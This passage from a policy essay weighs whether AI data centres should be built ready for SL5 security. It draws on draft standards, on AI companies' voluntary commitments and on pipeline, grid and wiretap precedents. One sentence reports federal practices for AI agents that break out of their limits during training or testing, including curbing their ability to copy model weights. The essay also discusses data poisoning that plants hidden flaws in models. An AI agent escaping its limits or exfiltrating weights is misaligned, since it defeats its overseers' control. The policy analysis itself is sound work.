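A developer could run the world's most capable model at an SL5 site without letting any outsider use it. The draft standard calls for intensive monitoring of the most trusted staff and restrictions on them after they leave. It also says companies may need government help with vetting, through classified contracts or new legal powers. A few executives and officials might then control a very powerful system that almost nobody else could examine, and the employees best placed to raise the alarm would have the most to fear from doing so.

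People who study civil liberties have raised similar worries about AI in general. In a Brennan Center for Justice brief, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Guariglia (2026), a policy analyst at EFF, urged Congress to be cautious about using AI for national security. EFF's summary of his testimony warns that government secrecy, combined with companies' closed technology, hides problems from the public and lawmakers.

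Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, objects to closed models from a defender's perspective. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), he said the attack on his company showed the importance of open-weight models, which defenders can run and quickly adapt themselves.

Supporters of SL5 can answer that much of this secrecy already exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. A radio shield would not reduce that access further. Weak security also doesn't spread power widely, because the most likely thief is a foreign intelligence agency, which can remove a model's safeguards and answers to no American court or auditor.

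Some of the controls could also restrain the people in charge. The draft requires two people to approve critical operations on protected models, so an executive who wanted to misuse one would need an accomplice. Gekker and colleagues suggest that hardware that keeps a model's weights locked inside could let a developer prove to outsiders where and how it runs the model. That would allow some outside scrutiny without giving outsiders the weights.

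These answers are good for a hall that is ready but not yet activated. They are less convincing after activation, because two executives can conspire and a government can decide what outside auditors see. A company or legislature that took the danger seriously would settle the terms before activation, for example by guaranteeing vetted places for independent auditors and protecting staff who report misconduct to regulators or Congress.

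### Objections to readiness and objections to a mandate

Several of these objections would leave a company free to prepare voluntarily.

| Objection | Against readiness itself | Only against a mandate | Only against activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and speed | Shielding might delay opening by months | Builders may go abroad | Research slows down |
| Basics first | Shielding is wasted if the developer never fixes the rest | Congress should deal with demonstrated risks first | None |
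| Theft matters less | Readiness is worth less if research doesn't become automated | The government imposes its own estimate of the risk on everybody | None |
| Concentrated power | Only that it makes activation more likely | Developers of open models pay to protect weights they will give away | Secrecy, vetting and state control |

A mandate would be particularly awkward for developers of open models. They may want protection from sabotage, but they have little reason to spend $400 million hiding weights they plan to publish within weeks. If lawmakers exempted them, a company might promise to publish a model, train it in an unshielded hall and then decide not to publish it.

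A policy can also fall between a mandate and a free choice. Tews (2026) asks in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* whether President Trump's voluntary framework for frontier models could become coercive in practice. Someone who shares that concern could reasonably support a published SL5 standard and still oppose private pressure on companies to adopt it.

Several modest doubts can together be enough to defeat the case for preparing now. Suppose the chance of needing SL5 is 15% instead of 20%, the developer has a 50% chance of fixing its ordinary security in time, and the harm that readiness would avoid is $5 billion instead of $10 billion. Readiness is then worth $375 million to society, slightly less than it costs.

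That would be a reason to prepare fewer halls, but not necessarily to prepare none. Preparing two of the ten halls on a campus would cost about $80 million. If the developer could get half the benefit by keeping its most sensitive models there, those two halls would be worth about $190 million. Its largest training runs would not fit in them and would have to stay in the unprotected part of the site.

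## Is there a standard good enough to require?

A government that required even two data halls to be ready for SL5 would have to define "ready". A company that volunteers can work from an unfinished standard, because its engineers can fill the gaps with their own judgement and adjust when a new version comes out. An inspector who can stop a data centre from opening needs written rules on which parts of the site are covered, what they must withstand and how to measure it. Otherwise the owner can argue that almost anything complies. People who agree about the danger may therefore disagree about a mandate, because some think nobody has yet written the rules it would enforce.

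RAND (2024) published its five security levels as guidelines that "should not be seen as requirements or part of a compliance regime". Several organisations have since tried to write something more exact.

### What the 2026 documents cover

The main government text is NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. It lists threats to these zones, from stolen models to corrupted firmware, and suggests remedies such as better logging and human approval of critical actions. NIST took comments from 27 July to 25 September and does not appear to have published a revised version since.

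The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative, and these account for most of the slow features in SL5 readiness. It is also an analysis rather than a list of requirements. For example, it says that some high-security sites can limit how fast data leaves, but doesn't specify a limit. Guo and Tomlinson themselves write that AI data-centre security lacks established standards, and they present their work as groundwork for later guidelines.

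A government could instead enforce an older standard, but that would leave significant gaps, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Its gap analysis compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53, with the needs of a single-owner site that trains frontier models. The older standards work well in the settings they were written for, but they focus on traffic entering and leaving a site. Most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. The standards also include too little on checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that engineers save so they can restart after a crash. A thief who takes a checkpoint has the model as it stood when the copy was saved. The foundation recommends an overlay on SP 800-53, the form the SL5 Task Force chose a month later.

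RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) also draws on SP 800-53, adapting 262 of its controls to protect model weights against organised criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 kinds of attack, and RAND expects that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. That timescale makes SL3 a plausible legal minimum, but it also means that few of the controls have to be designed into the building.

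The leading companies may not need to improve their security much. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

ETSI, a European standards body, has also published a specification, TS 104 033, for the computing platforms that run AI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), it forbids remote access to accounts with full administrator rights and calls for isolation between customers who share a chip. It also covers encryption, secure start-up, tamper-proof logs and the recovery of interrupted training runs. The article describes no requirements covering walls or radio leaks.

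| Document | Status | Scope | What a readiness rule would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson) | Draft, July 2026 | Computing environment | Testable requirements, and rules for the building, suppliers and staff |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Published, August 2026 | Model weights, against criminals and insiders | Defences against leading states |
| ETSI TS 104 033 (Help Net Security) | Published by June 2026 | Computing platform | Rules for the building and staff |
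| SL5 draft 0.1 (Thiergart and colleagues) | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | Slow features needed for SL5 | Settled values and an outside body to approve sites |

NIST's publications since September have mostly been about incidents. On 16 October, NIST and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break out of their limits during training or testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The practices include restricting the agents' ability to copy model weights. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to update NIST's general guidance on incidents. The practices and the updated guidance could help a developer run a site safely, but they would not include instructions for building one.

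### Questions the SL5 draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues name three questions that could change their design, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. They describe their five-level vetting scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, but a company can't search an intelligence agency's files for a job applicant's foreign contacts.

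Requiring two people to approve critical operations makes up for some of this. Suppose each of 200 trusted employees has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of being a spy whom the vetting missed. The company then has an 87% chance of employing at least one spy, but the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both spies is only 1 in 10,000. The protection is weaker if spies can choose their partners, so NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty. A law could require these procedures, because an inspector can check that the company interviewed its staff and that its software rejects a single approval, but it could not require a success rate, because nobody can count the spies the vetting missed.

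An attacker who can't reach the weights may still be able to poison the training data by planting text, code or images that give the model a hidden flaw. Under the draft, all outside data stays in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until software has screened it. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and that the necessary breakthrough may never come.

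Each company may decide how strict its screening should be, and this choice greatly affects the workload. If the software checks a billion harmless documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, people must review a million documents. At a minute each, that would keep about eight people busy for a year. If it wrongly flags 1%, the company needs more than 80 people, and a poisoned document may still get through. A government could require a separate staging area now, because it takes up floor space and affects the network layout. Any required detection rate would be a guess, since nobody can test the software against attacks that haven't been devised yet.

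The third uncertainty is whether long-distance links can be secured against the strongest states. The draft's two encryption devices from different manufacturers offer much less protection if both use the same mathematical method and someone breaks it. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA has called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, although the agency and other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread.

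The answer affects where companies should build. Guo and Tomlinson describe training across several sites as a way around the power and cooling limits of a single site, and give Microsoft's dedicated fibre network as an example. A regulator can't yet tell a developer with three medium-sized sites whether it could train across them at SL5 or should build one large site instead.

These last two problems are smaller at a site that only runs finished models, because it takes in no training data and doesn't need to exchange training updates with other sites. Customers' prompts can still carry attacks, though, and a model poisoned elsewhere would remain flawed. This helps explain why RAND concluded in August that SL5 sites of this kind are possible with today's technology. RAND's design separates the system into strictly divided parts joined by data diodes, which let information pass in only one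 direction. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so a government that wanted a binding SL5 standard soon could start with its own sites for running models.

### Secure rooms and secure chips

The rules for secure rooms are close to enforceable. They come from ICD 705, which US agencies already use, so some architects have designed such rooms and some officials have approved them. An inspector can see whether every entrance has a mantrap and whether the walls meet the ceiling without a gap.

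A law would have to change two things in the draft. First, how much of ICD 705 applies depends on which threats the company fears, so two companies could build quite different walls and both claim to comply. Second, the draft makes the company's own chief security officer, or the site's security manager, responsible for accreditation, the formal decision that a facility meets the standard and may be used. That is fine when a company adopts the standard voluntarily, but a legislature would want an outsider to decide. The legislature could settle both points without new research.

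Some engineering questions remain, such as how to shield the large openings that cooling requires. Thiergart and colleagues say that ICD 705 may need an update or an extra overlay for AI data centres. The programme for NIST's July workshop lists a talk on such an overlay, called AI705, by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the SL5 draft. Until AI705 is ready, a regulator could require the existing rules and let an independent engineer approve exceptions for cooling.

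Tamper-resistant accelerators are much further away. The chips on sale in March 2026 did not meet the draft's requirements, so a law that required compliance immediately would leave owners with nothing legal to buy. The regulator would have to exempt everybody or stop construction. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that Thiergart and colleagues cite, is some evidence that better chips are possible. It lets the accelerator protect its own memory without relying on the host processor to be secure. But a manufacturer still has to turn the research into a product, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers have limited bargaining power because suppliers are so few.

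The term "tamper protection" is also ambiguous. It could mean a seal that shows when someone has opened a case, or a chip that erases its secrets when someone drills into it. The draft avoids this ambiguity for network encryption devices by requiring validation to level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic equipment. A rule for accelerators would need an equally definite test that specifies which attacks the chip must withstand and for how long.

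The table applies the same reasoning to the other slow features. Its verdicts are a judgement based on the drafts, which do not sort the features this way.

| Feature | Specific enough to require now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous walls, mantraps, alarms | Yes | Agencies already build to these rules |
| Room shielding and power conditioning | Yes | Federal specifications exist, once the government decides which parts apply |
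| Protected cable routes | Yes | A federal specification exists |
| Staging area for outside data | Yes | The company can improve the screening software later |
| Supplier inventory and terms for subcontractors | Yes | NIST guidance on supply chains exists |
| Shielded racks | Only the space for them | The 100-decibel figure is not settled |
| Staff vetting | Only the procedure | Private checks may not be enough |
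| One site large enough for the biggest training runs | No | Depends on whether long-distance links can be secured |
| Tamper-resistant accelerators | No, but a law could set a future date | No suitable product, and no agreed test |

The "yes" rows cover most of what an architect needs to know. The open questions are serious objections to requiring full SL5, but weaker objections to requiring a shielded building.

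### How guidance becomes an obligation

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, but a law firm's article on Mondaq, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, explains that the guidance becomes binding when a contract or another rule refers to it. Federal contracting rules and FedRAMP require contractors to implement SP 800-53, and some purchases also require SP 800-161, which covers supply chains. SP 800-171 became binding on defence suppliers in a similar way, years before CMMC added outside certification. According to the article, contracts may one day include the final version of SP 800-239 too.

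SL5 readiness could follow the same route. NIST would publish a construction overlay, and an agency would name it in the terms of its next AI contract. The winning developer would pass those terms on to its cloud company, which would pass them on to the landlord.

Guidance often needs editing before an agency can require it. SP 800-53 deliberately leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and the SL5 draft fills in only some of them. For instance, the draft calls for companies to require two people for sensitive commands but leaves each company to decide which commands are sensitive. A contractor could comply by writing a very short list, so the agency would have to write the list into the contract. The agency would also have to name a particular edition of the standard, because otherwise an update could put a landlord in breach partway through construction.

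NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems, such as classified military networks, unless the officials responsible for those systems agree. This matters because Pentagon contracts are among the most likely to include an SL5 condition. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information. A contractor that already meets those requirements could then see what SL5 adds.

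RAND has outlined four ways to organise compliance, and some need a more precise standard than others. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, authorise developers for federal use, or leave certification to an industry consortium. Companies could also regulate themselves while the government helped with standards, intelligence and expertise. Self-regulation could start with the SL5 draft as it is, but a consortium would need a text nearly as exact as a regulator's, because a certificate means little if two assessors would disagree about whether the same data centre complies.

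Even voluntary guidance has some influence. Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, observes that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow NIST's frameworks as more secure. A landlord might therefore follow a NIST construction overlay before any contract required it.

### Naming a feature or naming a result

Existing texts vary in how specific they are. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, from December 2025, focuses mostly on results. According to Betancourt, it offers considerations rather than specific requirements, such as ensuring that the relevant teams understand which business outcomes rely on AI. A company can apply this to almost any system, but an inspector would struggle to fail anyone on it. ETSI's ban on remote administrator access is far easier to enforce because an inspector can try to log in remotely. However, a site can pass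 that test and still be insecure if an attacker finds another way in.

For shielding, a rule could set a limit that an inspector can measure, such as the strongest signal allowed at the outer fence. This would avoid the argument over whether racks need 100 decibels of shielding. In open air, a radio signal loses roughly 20 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold. A site with its fence 100 metres from the racks could therefore use 80-decibel shielding and leak no more at the fence than a site with 100-decibel shielding and a fence at 10 metres. An owner with plenty of land would spend less on shielding than an owner in a city, who would need a stronger shield.

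A limit on signal leakage at the fence does not protect against an attacker inside it, such as a technician who carries a receiver into the hall. Power cables can also carry a signal further than open air does. The rule would therefore still have to require a few specific features, including mantraps, power conditioning and some minimum shielding around the racks.

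## Do voluntary security commitments last?

A company that has promised to build a shielded hall can change its mind until construction starts. People who distrust informal pressure say that companies usually do, because security costs much more to deliver than to promise. AI companies have made public promises about security since 2023, which is long enough to check some of them. Two older industries, pipelines and electricity, relied on voluntary security or reliability rules until a disaster led the government to make them binding.

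### The promise to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to protect the weights of unreleased models by investing in cybersecurity, guarding against insider threats and limiting access to the staff who needed it. It did not specify which attackers this protection had to stop, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

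*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no tests based on the eight commitments, using evidence each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 results, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

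The companies did much worse on weight security, which had three tests. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none passed all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft passed two each, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme against insider threats. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The 17% figure must be right, because the five companies that scored above zero passed at most two tests each, which limits the average to about 21%.

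A company that scored zero published no proof that it had kept its promise, but it may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to reveal their defences to potential thieves. Meta, which scored zero, was publicly releasing the weights of its main models at the time, and the promise covered only unreleased weights.

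Secrecy probably doesn't explain all the low scores. The companies averaged only 34% on rewards for outsiders who report security flaws, and there is little point in offering a reward that nobody hears about. By contrast, all 16 had described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models. This pattern fits the sceptics' claim, but the scores come from a single date, so they can't show whether any company's security improved or worsened after it made the promise.

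### What the companies' own policies say

Many developers have also written their own policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The table compares five policies, using the February 2026 version of Anthropic's and 2025 versions of the others. The 2025 versions may not match what those companies would promise today.

| Company | Strongest protection of weights | What triggers it |
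|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation for the whole industry | Models that could help experts make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, or double the pace of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind | SL4, also as a recommendation | Models that could fully automate AI research |
| OpenAI | Its own "High" standard, with a stricter "Critical" one still to be written | Models that reach "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology or cyberattacks |
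| Meta | Protection against hacking and theft, as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | Models that pose a "critical" risk of catastrophe |
| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | None, since it applies to current models |

None of these versions commits a company to SL5 or to any feature of a building. Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

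The triggers also come too late for construction. A company can restrict access to a model after a worrying test result, but by then its data centre is already built. Anthropic (2026) says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, that its systems might be able to automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. A data centre approved in late 2026 would open more than a year later. A company that waited for the trigger before ordering shielding would have to retrofit it.

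### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, so outsiders can see what has changed. In May 2025, the month its ASL-3 security standard took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered the threat from sophisticated insiders. Previously, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it narrowed the commitment.

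Anthropic did carry out the rest. Its ASL-3 report lists limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve certain actions, both of which also appear in the SL5 draft. These defences were meant to guard against non-state attackers, and the company could add them to data centres that were already running.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, made a much larger change by dropping the pledge to pause development. Anthropic gave several reasons besides the fear of falling behind its rivals. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company also doubted that it could meet the highest security levels alone, and cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. It said it could have defined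 the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises a delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither covers a close race against a rival without strong safeguards, when a delay would hurt the company most.

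The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the change as Anthropic giving up on hard commitments, but credits the company with admitting this openly before it had to break one. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The promises it weakened were about protections it had not yet built, which would include SL5 readiness.

Laws that make companies follow their published frameworks may not prevent such changes. Anthropic addresses those laws in separate documents, including one called the Frontier Compliance Framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this second framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Protecting those models is the main priority of the SL5 draft. If Calvin is right, the more ambitious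 framework has less legal force.

### Security work that no law required

Anthropic replaced some of its old commitments with roadmap goals, which it grades publicly but does not treat as binding. One goal was to build a small working model of AI research under extreme security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the successive versions.

| Date in 2026 | State of the project |
|---|---|
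| 19 February | Anthropic considers a mock research environment with isolated networks and matching physical controls |
| 2 April | Work has begun, with a list of components, costs and timelines due by 15 May |
| 5 May | The deadline moves to 30 September so that staff can work on broader security improvements, and the company doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one or two years |
| 19 October | The company has built a prototype and started to put some of the controls into use, but has done little on physical controls |

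The deadline slipped by four and a half months, but Anthropic did most of the work and now plans to run some finished models in isolated environments. This is evidence that non-binding goals can achieve something. But Anthropic set aside the physical controls, the part of the project closest to SL5 readiness, "in favor of other work". In October it added a goal on the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own, but the announcement doesn't mention shielding. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of the wider set of improvements by July 2027, so it could meet that target and still leave out the most expensive item.

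Stronger evidence came on 30 November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment with human values. The company said no incident had prompted the delay. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and begun moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

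Nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic paused part of its work for six weeks, which is a long time when leading American developers are only a few months apart. A company's written promises may therefore understate, as well as overstate, what it is willing to do.

This example calls for some caution. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when training begins. The company also decides for itself when its security is good enough. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. That makes the delay more believable than a press release would, but a prospectus is meant to protect investors, who may be happy if a company drops an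 expensive security plan.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that good practices spread partly through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Job candidates are more likely to have heard of a six-week delay than of radio shielding, so this pressure may do little to improve the security of buildings. Amodei also wants legislation, and Business Today reports his view that voluntary commitments are not enough on their own.

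### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

Until 2021, American pipeline companies followed voluntary security guidelines from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The guidelines recommended stricter measures for critical facilities and let companies decide which facilities were critical. In December 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered riskiest had identified no critical facilities.

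In May 2021 criminals broke into Colonial Pipeline's network using the password to an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. Colonial shut down its pipeline, which carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The company had earlier put off a voluntary security review by the TSA.

TSA issued its first binding directive about three weeks after the attack. Companies had to appoint a security coordinator, report incidents within 12 hours and compare their defences with the guidelines. A second directive in July ordered specific technical measures, and operators complained that some didn't suit pipeline equipment. In 2022 TSA instead set required results, such as keeping the pipeline's control systems safe when hackers get into the office network, and let each company propose how to achieve them, subject to TSA's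 approval.

The directives let TSA require work that companies had been free to postpone. It is less clear whether they prevented any attacks. There appears to be no public measure of pipeline security before and after 2021, and the absence of another shutdown on the scale of Colonial's is weak evidence, because such shutdowns were already rare.

TSA could act within weeks because a company can change passwords and separate networks while the pipeline is running. An emergency directive after the theft of a model could also quickly improve an AI developer's ordinary security, but it would come too late to influence how the data centre's walls were built.

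### The grid after the 2003 blackout

The North American electricity industry set up its own reliability body, now called NERC, after a blackout in 1965. For decades NERC relied on peer pressure to get power companies to follow its rules. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed, and a software fault kept its alarms from sounding. The failure spread, cutting power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators from the two governments found several violations of NERC's voluntary rules, and their first recommendation was to make such rules binding.

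Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, and the first rules became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The industry continued to draft the rules through NERC, but a federal regulator now had to approve them. This is one way to make a voluntary standard mandatory while keeping the engineers who wrote it involved, and Congress could give the SL5 Task Force a similar role.

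Tree-trimming did improve, and outages caused by trees growing into major power lines became rare. An inspector can easily see whether a company has cut its trees. The record on cybersecurity is less encouraging. The binding cybersecurity rules that the regulator approved in 2008 let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer told the industry that only 29% of the owners and operators of power plants had identified even one. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, such as the size of a power plant.

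The pipeline companies had used the same loophole under voluntary guidelines, so making a rule binding does not close it. Developers would probably respond similarly to a readiness law that let them decide which of their models needed SL5. A test based on electrical or computing power would give them less discretion.

The first enforceable grid rules came nearly four years after the blackout. If Congress acted at the same speed after a major theft in 2027, a construction rule would take effect in about 2031, and the first data centres approved under it would open in about 2033.

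These two cases show that companies may neglect even cheap precautions, such as multi-factor authentication or tree trimming, when nobody can insist on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* concedes that it can be "tempting to deprioritize security" when everything is going well. The cases can't show how often voluntary security fails, because people study them for what went badly wrong, while an industry that keeps its promises attracts little attention.

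### Promises and finished walls

Most of this evidence concerns procedures that a company has to keep paying for, such as vetting, monitoring and escort rules. These take time every week, so the company saves money whenever it relaxes them. Nearly all the cost of shielding, by contrast, comes at the start.

In the running example, a company builds in readiness only if it puts *q*, the chance of needing SL5, above about 27%. Once the building is finished, the $400 million has been spent and the company only has to weigh the upkeep. Suppose inspecting and repairing the shielding costs $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years. Readiness would save the company $1.5 billion if it needed SL5, so it would maintain the shielding as long as *q* stayed above about 3%. It could therefore become far less worried about foreign spies and still have reason to keep up the repairs.

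Commitments about chips fall somewhere in between. A company is unlikely to remove tamper protection from accelerators it already owns, but it can buy cheaper ones without the protection when it next replaces its equipment. It therefore has to keep its commitment with every new order, not just until construction is finished, as with walls.

That period is still long enough for a company to back out. A developer that announces a shielded data centre in January can remove the shielding from the drawings in June, and outsiders may never find out. An official who relies on informal pressure would do better to ask, before the design is final, for steps that are costly to reverse, such as a lease that names the shielding standard or a paid order for the racks.

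## Do rules to build in a future capability work, and can they be checked?

A company that has paid for shielding will probably keep it, but somebody still has to check whether the builders sealed every joint and whether the company could upgrade the site to SL5 within six months. Two earlier sets of rules, one for telephone networks and one for power stations, also made companies prepare for something they might never have to do.

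### The wiretap law of 1994

In the early 1990s, mobile phones and digital networks were making it harder for American police to listen to suspects' calls. Congress responded in October 1994 with the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA; U.S. Code, 1994), which requires a telephone company to ensure that its equipment can isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them with a court order. The duty applies even to a company that has never received such an order, which makes it similar to a readiness mandate.

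Who paid for changes depended on the age of the equipment. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement orders* (1994) and the sections after it let the government pay for changes to equipment installed by 1 January 1995, and authorised $500 million for this. If the government did not agree to a company's request for payment, the old equipment counted as compliant until the company replaced or significantly upgraded it. Companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves.

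Telecommunications carriers had four years to comply. In March 1998, with seven months left, they had not modified any equipment and the FBI had not paid them anything, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General.

The main cause was a dispute over the technical standard, which the law left the industry to write. The FBI published its requirements in June 1996. The industry's December 1997 standard left out nine capabilities the Justice Department wanted, such as hearing callers on hold in a conference call. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, ordered companies to provide six of the nine. The industry appealed, and a court sent four of the six back to the FCC. The FCC confirmed all six in April 2002, almost six years after the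 FBI published its requirements. A law that required shielded racks before anyone had settled the 100-decibel figure could lead to a similar dispute.

The FCC moved the deadline to 2000, then 2002, then 2004. In 2006 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General published the FBI's estimates of how many switches, the computers that connect calls, had working wiretap software.

| Equipment | Switches with working software |
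|---|---|
| Landline | 10–20% |
| Mobile, installed by January 1995 | About 50% |
| Mobile, installed later | About 90% |

These estimates are unreliable. An earlier audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), gives the landline figure in one place as a share of all equipment and in another as a share of the software already installed. Only about 42% of landline switches had the software, so if the second version is right, only 4–8% of all landline switches could carry out a wiretap. Yet five landline companies interviewed for the 2006 report claimed that 54% of their switches complied. Nobody could establish the true figure, because the law did not require companies to prove compliance and the FCC did not know how many companies there were.

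The law worked much better for new equipment. Three mobile companies told the auditors that all 872 of their switches complied, and almost 90% of wiretaps were on mobile systems. Companies could order the capability with a new switch, whereas most landline switches dated from before 1995 and needed a retrofit. This supports asking for SL5 features at the design stage. It also suggests that a law exempting finished sites until their next major upgrade may leave those sites unprepared for a long time.

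### Paying for software that nobody switched on

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) reports that the FBI spent $451.7 million from the fund on software licences and only $7.5 million on installing, activating and testing the software. Congress took back $40.3 million, which left $5,037.

The FBI bought the licences directly from a few manufacturers so that telephone companies could get the software for free. A government could pay the few companies that design AI chips in much the same way. But the auditors could not tell whether the FBI had paid reasonable prices, because the manufacturers refused to reveal their costs.

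The licences also did not oblige anyone to turn the software on. In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two companies about $2,500 per switch to do so. At that price, activating the software on all 11,742 older landline switches would have cost about $29 million, less than a tenth of what the licences cost. The comparison is rough because many switches did not yet have the software and other companies wanted far more, including one that asked for $170 million. A programme that pays for SL5 readiness should therefore agree the price of activation at the same time, while the company still wants the money.

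The one early exception was an agreement in February 2002 between the FBI and the telephone company Qwest to prepare the Salt Lake City area before the Winter Olympics, which gave both sides a deadline that regulators could not extend.

A court could fine a company up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply, but by 2006 the FBI had brought no enforcement cases. Much of the old equipment counted as compliant because nobody had paid to change it, and extensions covered the newer equipment. An industry representative told the auditors that the lack of cases showed that no company had failed in its duty. But some state and local police forces said there were no cases because they did not bother to get a court order when they already knew the company could not carry it out.

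SL5 readiness would be harder to judge from experience than wiretap readiness. American courts authorised more than 1,000 wiretaps a year, so the police found out which networks worked, but a data centre may never need to activate SL5. Delay would also do more damage, because a telephone company can still install the software after a two-year extension, while a data centre given the same extension may open with walls unsuited to SL5. The task is easier in one respect, because a regulator can count the large AI data centres.

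### Hackers in the wiretap systems

Thirty years after Congress passed CALEA, Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, jointly said the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the hackers had accessed at least nine companies and the systems that handle such requests.

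It is less clear that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) notes that their methods were not public. Jacobs's *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty* describes flaws in routers and other devices at the edge of the networks. Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that a study for CISA had found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the networks in June 2022, and that CISA kept the study from the public for four years. The built-in wiretap capability was therefore a valuable target on networks that were weak in other ways.

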